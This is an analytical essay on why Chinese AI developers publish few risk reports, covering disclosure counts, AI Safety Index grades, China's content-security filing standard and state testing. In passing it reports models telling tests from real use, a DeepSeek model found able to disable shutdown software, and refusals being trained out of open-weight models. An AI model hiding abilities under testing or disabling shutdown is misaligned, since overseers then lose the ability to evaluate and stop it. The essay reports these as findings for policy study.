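# Why Chinese AI developers publish so little about the risks of their models

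## What is public risk reporting, and how can its absence be explained?

Public risk reporting is a developer's published account of how it tested a named AI model for harm and what it found, or of how it manages such risks. It mostly covers frontier risks, which are severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, large-scale manipulation, or loss of human control. Several large American developers publish such accounts with their major models, but the leading Chinese developers rarely do, though they release a great many models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found no safety disclosure for the great majority, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

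Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. A developer cannot recall such a model once it is released, so whoever runs it has to supply the safeguards without knowing what the developer knew about its risks.

### Tests, system cards and safety frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give real help in causing severe harm. For biological weapons, developers have worked with biologists to write difficult questions and then compared the model's long answers with those of experts. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has also run trials that measure how much a model helps novices, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a model looks weaker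 than it is if it refuses or they prompt it badly. This has become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

Results of such tests normally appear in a system card (or model card), a document published with a model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Here is an invented entry, for an imaginary model called E-1:

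> We gave 40 tasks to a version of E-1 that does not refuse requests. Each task involved breaking into a simulated company network. The model completed 9. Experienced human testers complete about 30. Our threshold for stronger safeguards is 20, so we are releasing E-1 with our standard protections.

This is useful to readers because it names the model and the task, gives the model's score and a human comparison, and states a decision that follows from the score. "E-1 went through rigorous safety testing" gives none of these details except the model's name, and a company can write that sentence about any model.

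The threshold of 20 would come from the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Real thresholds are usually described in words rather than numbers. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research; some also cover mass persuasion or models that copy themselves between servers. The twelve companies included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, but no Chinese company.

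In the Seoul commitments (formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments) of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. Bengio and colleagues write that most of this remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. It can still affect what companies do. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

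### The nine developers and the bodies around them

Four of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis review are established internet businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes Doubao. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes Hunyuan, and Baidu, the search company, makes Ernie. The other five started out as AI companies. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, is the best known abroad, because its R1 model of January 2025 led to the chipmaker Nvidia's one-day loss, the largest by any company in US stock market history (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. MiniMax and StepFun, both in Shanghai, build models for video and speech as well as text.

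The main regulator of Chinese AI developers is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content. Before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company must complete a filing, which is a registration with a security assessment. The technical standards come from TC260, a committee that works under the CAC's guidance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes TC260 as the country's leading AI standards body. Concordia AI is a Beijing AI safety organisation that also tests developers' models for frontier risks on its own platform.

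Two other bodies do a lot of testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed institute that trains large models and maintains OpenCompass, a widely used set of model tests. The laboratory has the skill to examine the nine companies' models, but *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand access to them before release. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with evaluation results, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* It is hard to argue that China simply forbids risk reporting when at least one institution close to the state has been able to publish it.

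The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not test models itself.

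### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". Translators often use both, as the newsletter ChinAI, which translates Chinese writing on AI, did in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Graylin and colleagues write that in Chinese debate the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to runaway systems or weapons, though they saw signs of a shift at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. People close to the regulators told them that the working definition was security and control of information. Much of that is content security, which aims to keep illegal, politically sensitive or harmful material out of a service's output.

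An *anquan* test, then, can cover a wide range of harms. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese institutes' evaluations ranged from outputs that damage the country's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. A benchmark's scope can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2024, CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark had headings such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI noticed that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes another state-led safety benchmark, which addresses data leaks and hallucinations among other concerns. Two careful people could therefore arrive at quite different totals of Chinese "safety disclosures", depending on which harms they include.

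### What silence can mean

A developer that publishes nothing about a model's risks may not have tested for them, may have tested and kept the results inside the company, or may have tested and reported the results only to the state.

Missing documentation is some evidence that a company did not test its models, particularly if it writes long technical papers about everything else, but it is not proof. China Economic Review's account of the SemiAnalysis review also warns that the companies could have tested in private. People nonetheless conclude from the lack of published tests that none took place. The LessWrong post *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk* states that Chinese companies are not testing for dangerous capabilities before they release frontier models, and cites DeepSeek's lack of documented safety testing as support.

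Chinese rules require testing before deployment, according to *Chinese AI*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, so there is little doubt that developers test the content their models produce. The results go to the regulator. Outsiders have to guess whether developers also test for frontier risks.

Some published risk findings come from organisations other than the developers. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of fifteen models, including two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu, and rated nine of the fifteen as medium risk. CAICT's tests have also found high risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports, so the public often cannot tell which models did badly. In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger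 safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Such findings are useful, but they are not public risk reporting by DeepSeek, and they don't show what the company had measured itself.

Whether tests were never run or their results were never published matters because it determines who knows about a danger. If nobody ran a test, the developer knows no more than its users do, but if a company or ministry has unpublished results, it could release them immediately.

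### Six explanations

Analysts, industry insiders and commentators have offered a range of reasons for the silence. They come down to six.

1. Domestic rules centre on content, so companies test for forbidden output, file the results with the state and regard the job as done.
2. The companies have too few safety staff and too little computing power to run frontier tests.
3. Their leaders doubt that frontier risks are real, or at least that they are near.
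4. They know more than they publish and stay silent on purpose, because a bad result could bring trouble with regulators, customers or foreign governments.
5. Nobody with any power over them, whether a legislature, an investor or a large customer, insists on a public report.
6. Western reporting is itself recent and fragile, so the Chinese companies are late to a habit that has not properly settled anywhere.

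People who know the industry defend most of these explanations. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. Leikeji, a Chinese technology outlet, has expressed doubt about Western safety reports, describing their showcasing of risk as "high-end marketing". Deliberate silence is harder to verify, because a company that practises it well leaves no evidence.

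The explanation based on Western fragility also differs from the others because it is a reason to think there is less to explain, rather than a cause inside a Chinese company.

### Four comparisons

Asking the companies why they publish so little would not settle the question, since a company that hides its results can give the same answer as one that has none. Comparisons are more useful because we would expect different patterns under different explanations.

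If lack of money keeps companies from reporting risks, richer companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent should publish more than StepFun. DeepSeek counts as a start-up, but in October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Safety staff and available chips are therefore better measures of a company's resources than its age, and they need to be checked each year.

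Comparing how a single company reports content risks and frontier risks holds its wealth and management constant. The tests still differ in cost. A content test needs a long list of prompts and some way to grade the answers, while a trial of whether a model helps people make biological weapons needs specialists, volunteers and weeks of work. Frontier risks also differ from one another. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. The think tank also tested coding models and found most of them poorly guarded against use in cyberattacks. If companies publish little because they doubt the risks, they should publish less about loss of control than about hacking.

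Earlier and later years give the weakest comparison, because so much changed at once. Chinese output of AI safety papers went from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, by Concordia AI's count in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for September and October 2026 include a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance. Over the same period the models grew more capable and the regulators' attention widened. A rise in reporting would fit almost any story. (Papers are also not reports: most research on safety says nothing about whether a particular product is dangerous.)

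The most telling comparison is between cases where a law, a customer or a scientific journal's reviewers required a report and cases where no one did. In December 2025, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in risk assessment disclosure at Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and also at two Western companies, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. By July 2026, with American and European compliance deadlines close, Meta and xAI were among the companies that had published fuller frameworks, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The timing suggests that deadlines matter, although the two findings do not measure quite the same thing, because a framework is not a test result.

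The table sets out what each explanation, taken alone, would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | Rich and poor companies | Content and frontier risks | Earlier and later years | Report demanded or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-centred rules | Little difference; all face the same regulator | Many content tests, few frontier tests | Testing changes when the rules change | Companies give the state what it asks for, in private |
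| Too few staff, too little computing power | Rich companies publish more | Cheap content tests get done, costly frontier tests do not | Reporting grows with budgets | Reports arrive late or thin |
| Doubt about the risks | No link with wealth | Silence mainly on frontier risks, above all loss of control | Reporting rises after alarming results or incidents | Companies do the minimum |
| Deliberate silence | Companies with most to lose publish least | Silence wherever results are bad, on either kind of risk | No steady rise; flattering results appear first | Detailed results appear fast, because they already exist |
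| Weak outside pressure | Foreign customers and investors matter more than wealth | Reports cover whatever outsiders ask about | Reporting rises as demands do | A large difference |
| Recent and fragile Western practice | Wealth matters little; newcomers lag in every country | Frontier reporting is patchy in the West too | Chinese companies follow some years behind | Western companies also slacken without a demand |

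Content-centred rules, scarce resources and doubt all predict more work on content than on frontier risks, so finding that pattern would do little to distinguish them. Comparing richer and poorer companies is a better test of scarcity, since no other explanation predicts that rich companies publish more. The best way to detect deliberate silence is to see how companies respond to requests, because a company that produces a detailed evaluation within weeks of being asked very probably had it already.

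More than one of these explanations can apply to the same company. A company with five safety staff will assign them to the filing it needs to launch, so both scarcity and content rules explain why it does not report other risks. Content rules and weak pressure are especially hard to distinguish, because a regulator that asks only about content is also not asking about weapons. The two explanations predict different responses to a foreign customer who asks for a frontier evaluation. The customer would get one if pressure was all that was missing, but not if the content rules had already taken up all the available staff time.

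## How much do Chinese developers publish about risk?

*Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, an October 2026 article by SemiAnalysis, has the fullest count so far of what Chinese developers have published. It also reviews what Chinese experts and company founders say about AI risk. SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for each of 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

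| What the analysts found | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A claim about safety, with no figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A mention only to the press or to investors | 3 | 0.4% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

China Economic Review reported that the public could read a result by launch day for only nine releases, or 1.1%. A looser rule that included the 13 releases with a bare claim or a remark to journalists or investors would only raise the share of releases that count from 3.6% to 5.1%.

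### What counted as a result

SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific result for a named model, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the Reuters story about the count. The result could come from a test of harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The invented report on E-1 in the previous section would qualify. If the developer wrote only that "E-1 went through rigorous safety testing", SemiAnalysis would place E-1 among the ten releases with a claim and no figures.

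The definition requires figures but accepts them on a wide range of safety topics. A single toxicity score counts as much as a long system card, so a company could be counted among the 31 by showing that its chatbot rarely produces insults. That result is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

Results on frontier risks are much rarer. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, looks at the nine releases that had results at launch. Four of the nine documents described behavioural safety, meaning how the model acts when people use it. Only three, out of 857 releases in total, included tests of the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of this kind.

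No large Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests of all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to ПРАЙМ, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish such reports. This comparison probably describes the gap better than the 3.6% figure, because it covers the most capable models on both sides and leaves out the toxicity scores.

### Late results

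Results for another 16 releases came after launch. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349, according to Antipov, who gives no timing for the remaining six of the 31.

A six-week delay matters a good deal for an open-weight model, because by then people have downloaded it, modified it and built products on it. A late report can still warn them, but outsiders cannot tell from it when the test took place or whether the results influenced the decision to release. A small team might have had no time to run the test before launch, or the company might have had the result all along and withheld it to see how the model was received.

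In the same count, the analysts found no published result for 93% of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Antipov calls this the most noticeable gap, since reasoning models are developing faster than any others. Still, about 7% did have a result, roughly twice the rate for all releases. Chinese developers seem to report somewhat more often on their newer and more capable models, though still very rarely.

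### Giants and start-ups

SemiAnalysis found results for 11 of the 540 models from the four established internet companies and for 20 of the 317 from the five start-ups. Without Alibaba, it found results for 24 of 619 models, which implies that Alibaba had results for 7 of its 238.

| Developers | Releases | With a result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu | 302 | 4 | 1.3% |
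| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The start-ups published 20 results, but would have published only six or seven at the giants' rate. This counts against the idea that companies stay silent because they lack money, which predicts that richer companies would publish more. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are among the Chinese companies most able to afford a safety team, yet together they published results for four models in almost six years.

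The difference is only limited evidence that wealth matters. The 20 results are not 20 independent decisions, because one document can cover several versions of a model, and one conscientious start-up could account for most of the results. The giants also have more businesses to serve, so they probably release more small, specialised models, such as speech recognisers and translation tools. Nobody expects developers to test such models for weapons risks. Comparing each company's best model would be a fairer test of whether wealth makes a difference.

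### Does the count exaggerate the gap?

The most obvious objection to the count is that it treats variants as separate models. Developers often release a model in several sizes, each in a raw version and a version trained for conversation. Suppose a company releases six sizes in both versions and publishes one careful safety report, on the largest conversational version. It would score 8%, because the report matches only one of its 12 releases, though many readers would say it had reported on its model.

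Leaving Alibaba out raises the rate only from 3.6% to 3.9%, even though its Qwen models come in many sizes and it accounts for more than a quarter of all the releases. Alibaba's rate is higher than that of the other three giants.

This check removes one company but leaves in every other company's variants, which could still distort the rate. As a rough illustration, if only one release in five was a distinct model, and all 31 results belonged to distinct models, the rate would be 31 out of about 171, or 18% instead of 3.6%. The rate at launch would be about 5%. More than four models in five would still have no published result, even with a definition that counts a toxicity score.

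The starting date also lowers the rate. A Chinese language model from 2021 could not have given anyone much help with a weapon, and the companies that made the Seoul commitments promised safety frameworks only in 2024. It makes little sense to blame a developer for not following a practice that barely existed anywhere, though this excuse is weaker for toxicity, since some Western papers already included measurements of it by 2021. Developers released nearly all of the reasoning models from late 2024 onwards, and the rate for these is 7%, which is higher but still low.

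The analysts may also have overlooked some results. Chinese companies publish in two languages and in many places, and a table near the end of a technical report is easy to miss. But for the true share to reach 10%, the analysts would have had to miss results in 55 releases.

A more serious weakness is that nobody seems to have made the same count for American or European developers. Google and Meta also release small models, research models and minor updates, and counting each of these since 2021 as a separate release would put their rates well below 100%. The 3.6% rate for China therefore shouldn't be compared with an assumed 100% for the United States. A fair comparison would apply the same definition to both countries and include only each company's most capable model at a given time.

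### How the Safety Index compares developers

The AI Safety Index comes closer to a fair comparison because it applies the same questions to Chinese and Western companies and concentrates on their flagship models. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces the index. It covers only three of the nine Chinese developers: Zhipu, Alibaba's cloud division and DeepSeek.

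For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert graded only the domains they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get each company's overall score. An A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

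The December 2025 edition used 35 of the same indicators and nearly the same panel, but did not include Mistral, the French developer.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
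| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

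The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem. The overall grades support this, since Mistral came last and xAI scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba.

The grades look different for risk assessment, the domain closest to public risk reporting. It covers the evaluations that companies have carried out on their flagship models, including tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders. All five American-owned companies passed, though xAI got only a D-. All three Chinese companies failed, and so did Mistral, which is French. On this evidence, American developers report more than Chinese developers do, but Chinese companies are not the only ones that report almost nothing.

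The three leading companies earned their C+ grades by describing ordinary practices: testing versions of their models that do not refuse requests, giving the models extra tools to bring out their full abilities, working with outside testers and paying people who found flaws. Even these companies had published no trials of whether their current flagship models help people cause harm. The reviewers found little of substance to assess from the companies ranked below Meta.

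### What the three Chinese companies disclosed

Zhipu was the only one of the three to answer the survey. The Future of Life Institute describes it as more transparent than the other Chinese companies, and credits it with building some safety research into its products and having some means of responding to incidents. The institute credits Alibaba with openness about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the wishes of its developers or users. The company also described two layers of safety work, one by the team that makes Qwen and one by its general security team. The institute listed no progress for DeepSeek.

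None of the three Chinese developers had published a safety framework. They also had not published their chatbots' standing instructions or a detailed account of how their models should behave, but neither had Google DeepMind or Meta, so those two omissions are weak evidence of anything specific to China.

Zhipu and Alibaba each got their best grade on current harms, a C- that put them ahead of Meta and xAI. Grades in this domain depend largely on how models perform in standard safety tests designed by outsiders, and on each company's safeguards and record of incidents. So a company can publish very little about risk and still have a model that does tolerably well in such tests. The C- also raises both companies' overall grades, which makes those grades a poor guide to how much the companies disclose.

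### How much weight the grades can bear

Small changes in the grades do not mean much. The letters round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C despite being only 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Between the two editions, Zhipu fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F. These drops do not necessarily mean that either company published less, because the institute had added two indicators on current harms, covering serious incidents and military use, and the panel had a new member.

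An F also covers every average below 0.7, so it doesn't necessarily mean a score of zero. Zhipu's three Fs cannot all be zeros, because its grades in the other three domains are too low to produce its overall score of 0.88 on their own. Some reviewers must have given Zhipu credit in at least one of the domains it failed.

Some indicators favour companies that take part in Western schemes. The grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company reports to a process set up by the G7, which does not include China, and whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could publish excellent test results and do none of these things. The Future of Life Institute tried to limit this problem by giving reviewers a summary of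 Chinese law and standards for each domain. It admits that a fair comparison is difficult, because American companies tend to make voluntary promises while Chinese companies tend to follow official standards, including drafts that are not yet in force.

This objection is weaker for risk assessment. Chinese and American companies can use the same test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and they can publish the results without signing anything.

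Like the SemiAnalysis count, the index cannot show what companies tested in private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, and so finds it hard to separate poor transparency from poor practice. The survey gave companies a chance to describe unpublished work, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The institute also cannot check what companies report, and assumes their official documents are truthful.

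Both measures are also slightly out of date. The index stops in early June 2026 and the count in mid-September, so neither includes the policy on systemic risk that DeepSeek has published since.

### Do start-ups really publish more?

Both the SemiAnalysis count and the index show that Chinese developers publish very little about frontier risks, but they are less consistent on which developers do better. In the count, start-ups published results about three times as often as the giants. In the index, the start-up Zhipu and the giant Alibaba score almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.87, and the start-up DeepSeek scores well below both.

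Part of the difference comes from what each measures. The index gives credit for safety teams, safeguards and test performance, and a large company can do well on those without publishing any results of its own. But "start-up" may also be the wrong category, and Zhipu and perhaps one or two others may publish more for reasons unrelated to their size. Five companies are too few to settle this, and the index covers only two of them.

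### Is it secrecy in general?

The Chinese companies might publish little about anything. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index can help test this because it covers much more than risk. Its 100 indicators include how a company obtained its training data, how much computing power it used, what its model can do and how people use it.

In the December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, the 13 companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the questions and the list of companies had also changed. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Alibaba and DeepSeek, graded for the first time, scored 26 and 32. OpenAI scored 35 and Meta 31.

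DeepSeek was about as open overall as OpenAI and Meta, but it failed the Safety Index's risk assessment, where OpenAI got a C+ and Meta a D+. Companies with similar openness scores may have disclosed quite different things, and a high score is not evidence that a company has tested its models for dangers. Still, DeepSeek has published a lot about how it builds its models, so a general preference for secrecy is a poor explanation for its silence on risk.

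## Do China's rules steer safety work towards content and away from public reports?

Chinese rules might explain why developers publish so little about risk, which general secrecy does not. The rules treat safety mainly as content security, which would lead developers to work on preventing forbidden output rather than on risks from weapons or loss of control. They also require results to go to the regulator, so a developer can submit its safety assessment without anyone expecting it to publish one.

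The rules could steer safety work towards content without discouraging public reports, but Chinese companies would then still publish plenty of results about content. If the rules only kept results private, regulators would be receiving thorough evaluations of frontier risks that nobody else could see.

SemiAnalysis, in *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, found no Chinese rule that bases duties on a model's capabilities or its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The European Union and California both use training compute to help decide which developers must report on severe risks. In China, a public chatbot faces the same test whether it runs on a company's small, old model or its best one.

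### From test questions to filing

The test comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences, such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of individual rights, such as privacy and reputation. Two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

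A company that wants to launch a text chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It samples each source of training data, before and after collecting it. It rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and updates them at least once a month.
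3. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and has people check the answers. It also runs at least 1,000 through software that looks for keywords or classifies the text. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tries at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted ones include questions about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether.
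5. It writes up the assessment and submits it to the regulator with its filing.
6. It assesses the model again after any important update.

The instruction to submit the report appears in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document on which the national standard is based.

The standard is formally a recommended standard, and the refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods. Companies still have good reason to meet those rates, because the standard exists partly to support the filing they must complete before launching a public service. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, is unsure how far China can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

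None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 of the 2,000 questions. A developer could use some of the remaining 870 to ask about nerve agents, under the heading for content that other laws prohibit, but the standard doesn't require it.

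The 2024 document did mention frontier risks. TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass rate for these risks, and did not require providers to submit anything about them. The 2025 standard dropped the instruction, so the text that developers use to prepare a filing became more narrowly about content. The drafters may have thought that such risks belonged in a different kind of document, since TC260 had by then published separate guidance on AI risks in general.

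### What a refusal rate measures

A content test can cover the same subject as a frontier risk without measuring that risk. Suppose a model called E-1 can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but refuses 98% of such requests. It would do well on the refusal test. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers would use a version that does not refuse, and find that E-1 could give a poisoner real help.

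Refusals give much less protection in an open-weight model than in one that users can reach only through the company's own service, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists this problem among the weaknesses of open models. The required test is therefore least informative for open-weight models, the kind for which Chinese developers are best known abroad.

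The standard also applies to services rather than to models as such. It covers companies that offer generated content to the public through interfaces such as a chat window or an API, and its definition doesn't mention model weights that people download and run themselves. The public registry of AI services also groups many models together. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, the many models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot appear there as three entries: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. SemiAnalysis counted 238 releases from Alibaba alone.

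A filing shows only that a service is fit for the Chinese public, which helps to explain why Chinese companies do not produce a system card for each model as a by-product of filing.

### Who reads the results

The 2025 standard requires providers to tell the public which people and uses a service suits, what its limitations are, and what personal information it collects, and to publish a summary of its models and algorithms. It does not require them to publish test results, so a company can comply fully without releasing a pass rate, a refusal rate or any test questions.

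The registry gives outsiders another partial view. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, it listed 3,739 generative AI tools when Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium analysed it in 2025. Few countries have a list of AI services that is nearly as complete. The registry shows who offers what, but not how a service performed in its safety tests.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who helped draft both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard, has described a similar arrangement for the most advanced models. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang, China's approach does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Even if developers did find something alarming, they would be expected to report it to officials rather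 than to the public.

Content tests provide the strongest evidence that private reporting matters in its own right. Developers of public chatbots in China had to run these tests before filing, but they hardly ever published a pass rate for a named model, which SemiAnalysis would have counted as a disclosure. A focus on content cannot explain why they so rarely published content results.

The pass mark may discourage companies from publishing their results. A model that scores 93% passes, but 7% of its answers contain something on the official list of risks. Few companies would want to publicise that their chatbot sometimes incites separatism or defames people, even if it does so only under hostile questioning. The regulator might not welcome the publicity either. This explanation is plausible, but no source shows that companies reason this way.

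### Safety as compliance

People in the industry describe safety work in a way that fits this explanation. After the World AI Conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues reported that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than as a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. This account comes from conversations with unnamed contacts at one event, so it is better evidence of a common attitude than of what any particular company does.

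In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that its experts had praised Chinese companies for several practices that domestic regulation requires, including labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Chinese companies evidently can carry out safety measures when the state insists on them, but this fits an explanation based on weak outside pressure as well as it fits one based on China's rules.

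The checking that the standard requires does not seem extensive enough to crowd out other safety work, at least at the biggest companies. For a text chatbot, the main manual checks cover about 5,600 items: 1,000 answers, 600 tests of refusal and 4,000 pieces of training data. At a minute each, one person could finish in about 93 hours. Making the model good enough to pass and monitoring the service afterwards each take far more work, which might well strain a small start-up. But Alibaba or Tencent could do all this and still evaluate whether its best model can help with cyberattacks. It is more plausible that companies of this size treat safety work as finished once they meet the rules than that the rules leave them no time for more.

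### What CAICT tests and whom it names

State-affiliated testing goes beyond the content standard, but it has a similar problem with public reporting. In July 2025, CAICT evaluated fifteen models that write code, which can help an attacker if their safeguards are poor. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the best rating, according to ChinAI.

After finding these coding tests, ChinAI withdrew its earlier judgement that CAICT's benchmark was narrowing its focus to hallucination. In 2025 CAICT tested for more than forbidden speech and factual errors, so Chinese testing is not solely about content.

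The reports do not help the public much, because CAICT anonymises most of its results. One finding concerned "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. A hospital or bank choosing a model would want to know which one that was. CAICT does sometimes name a model. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it still looked for sensitive content, in the reasoning of DeepSeek's then-new R1 model. It found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk.

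CAICT may leave company names out of its reports partly so that companies keep taking part in its tests. It works with an industry alliance to recruit developers, and a company would have less reason to volunteer if a bad score might appear beside its name. This is a guess about CAICT's motive, but any tester that depends on cooperation faces a trade-off between disclosure and participation.

Other Chinese benchmarks had not filled the gap by mid-2025. ChinAI found that SuperCLUE, a group that ranks Chinese models, had last updated its safety benchmark in January 2024. Flames, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with Fudan University, had received no update since December 2023. Of the three, only CAICT published new results regularly, every quarter.

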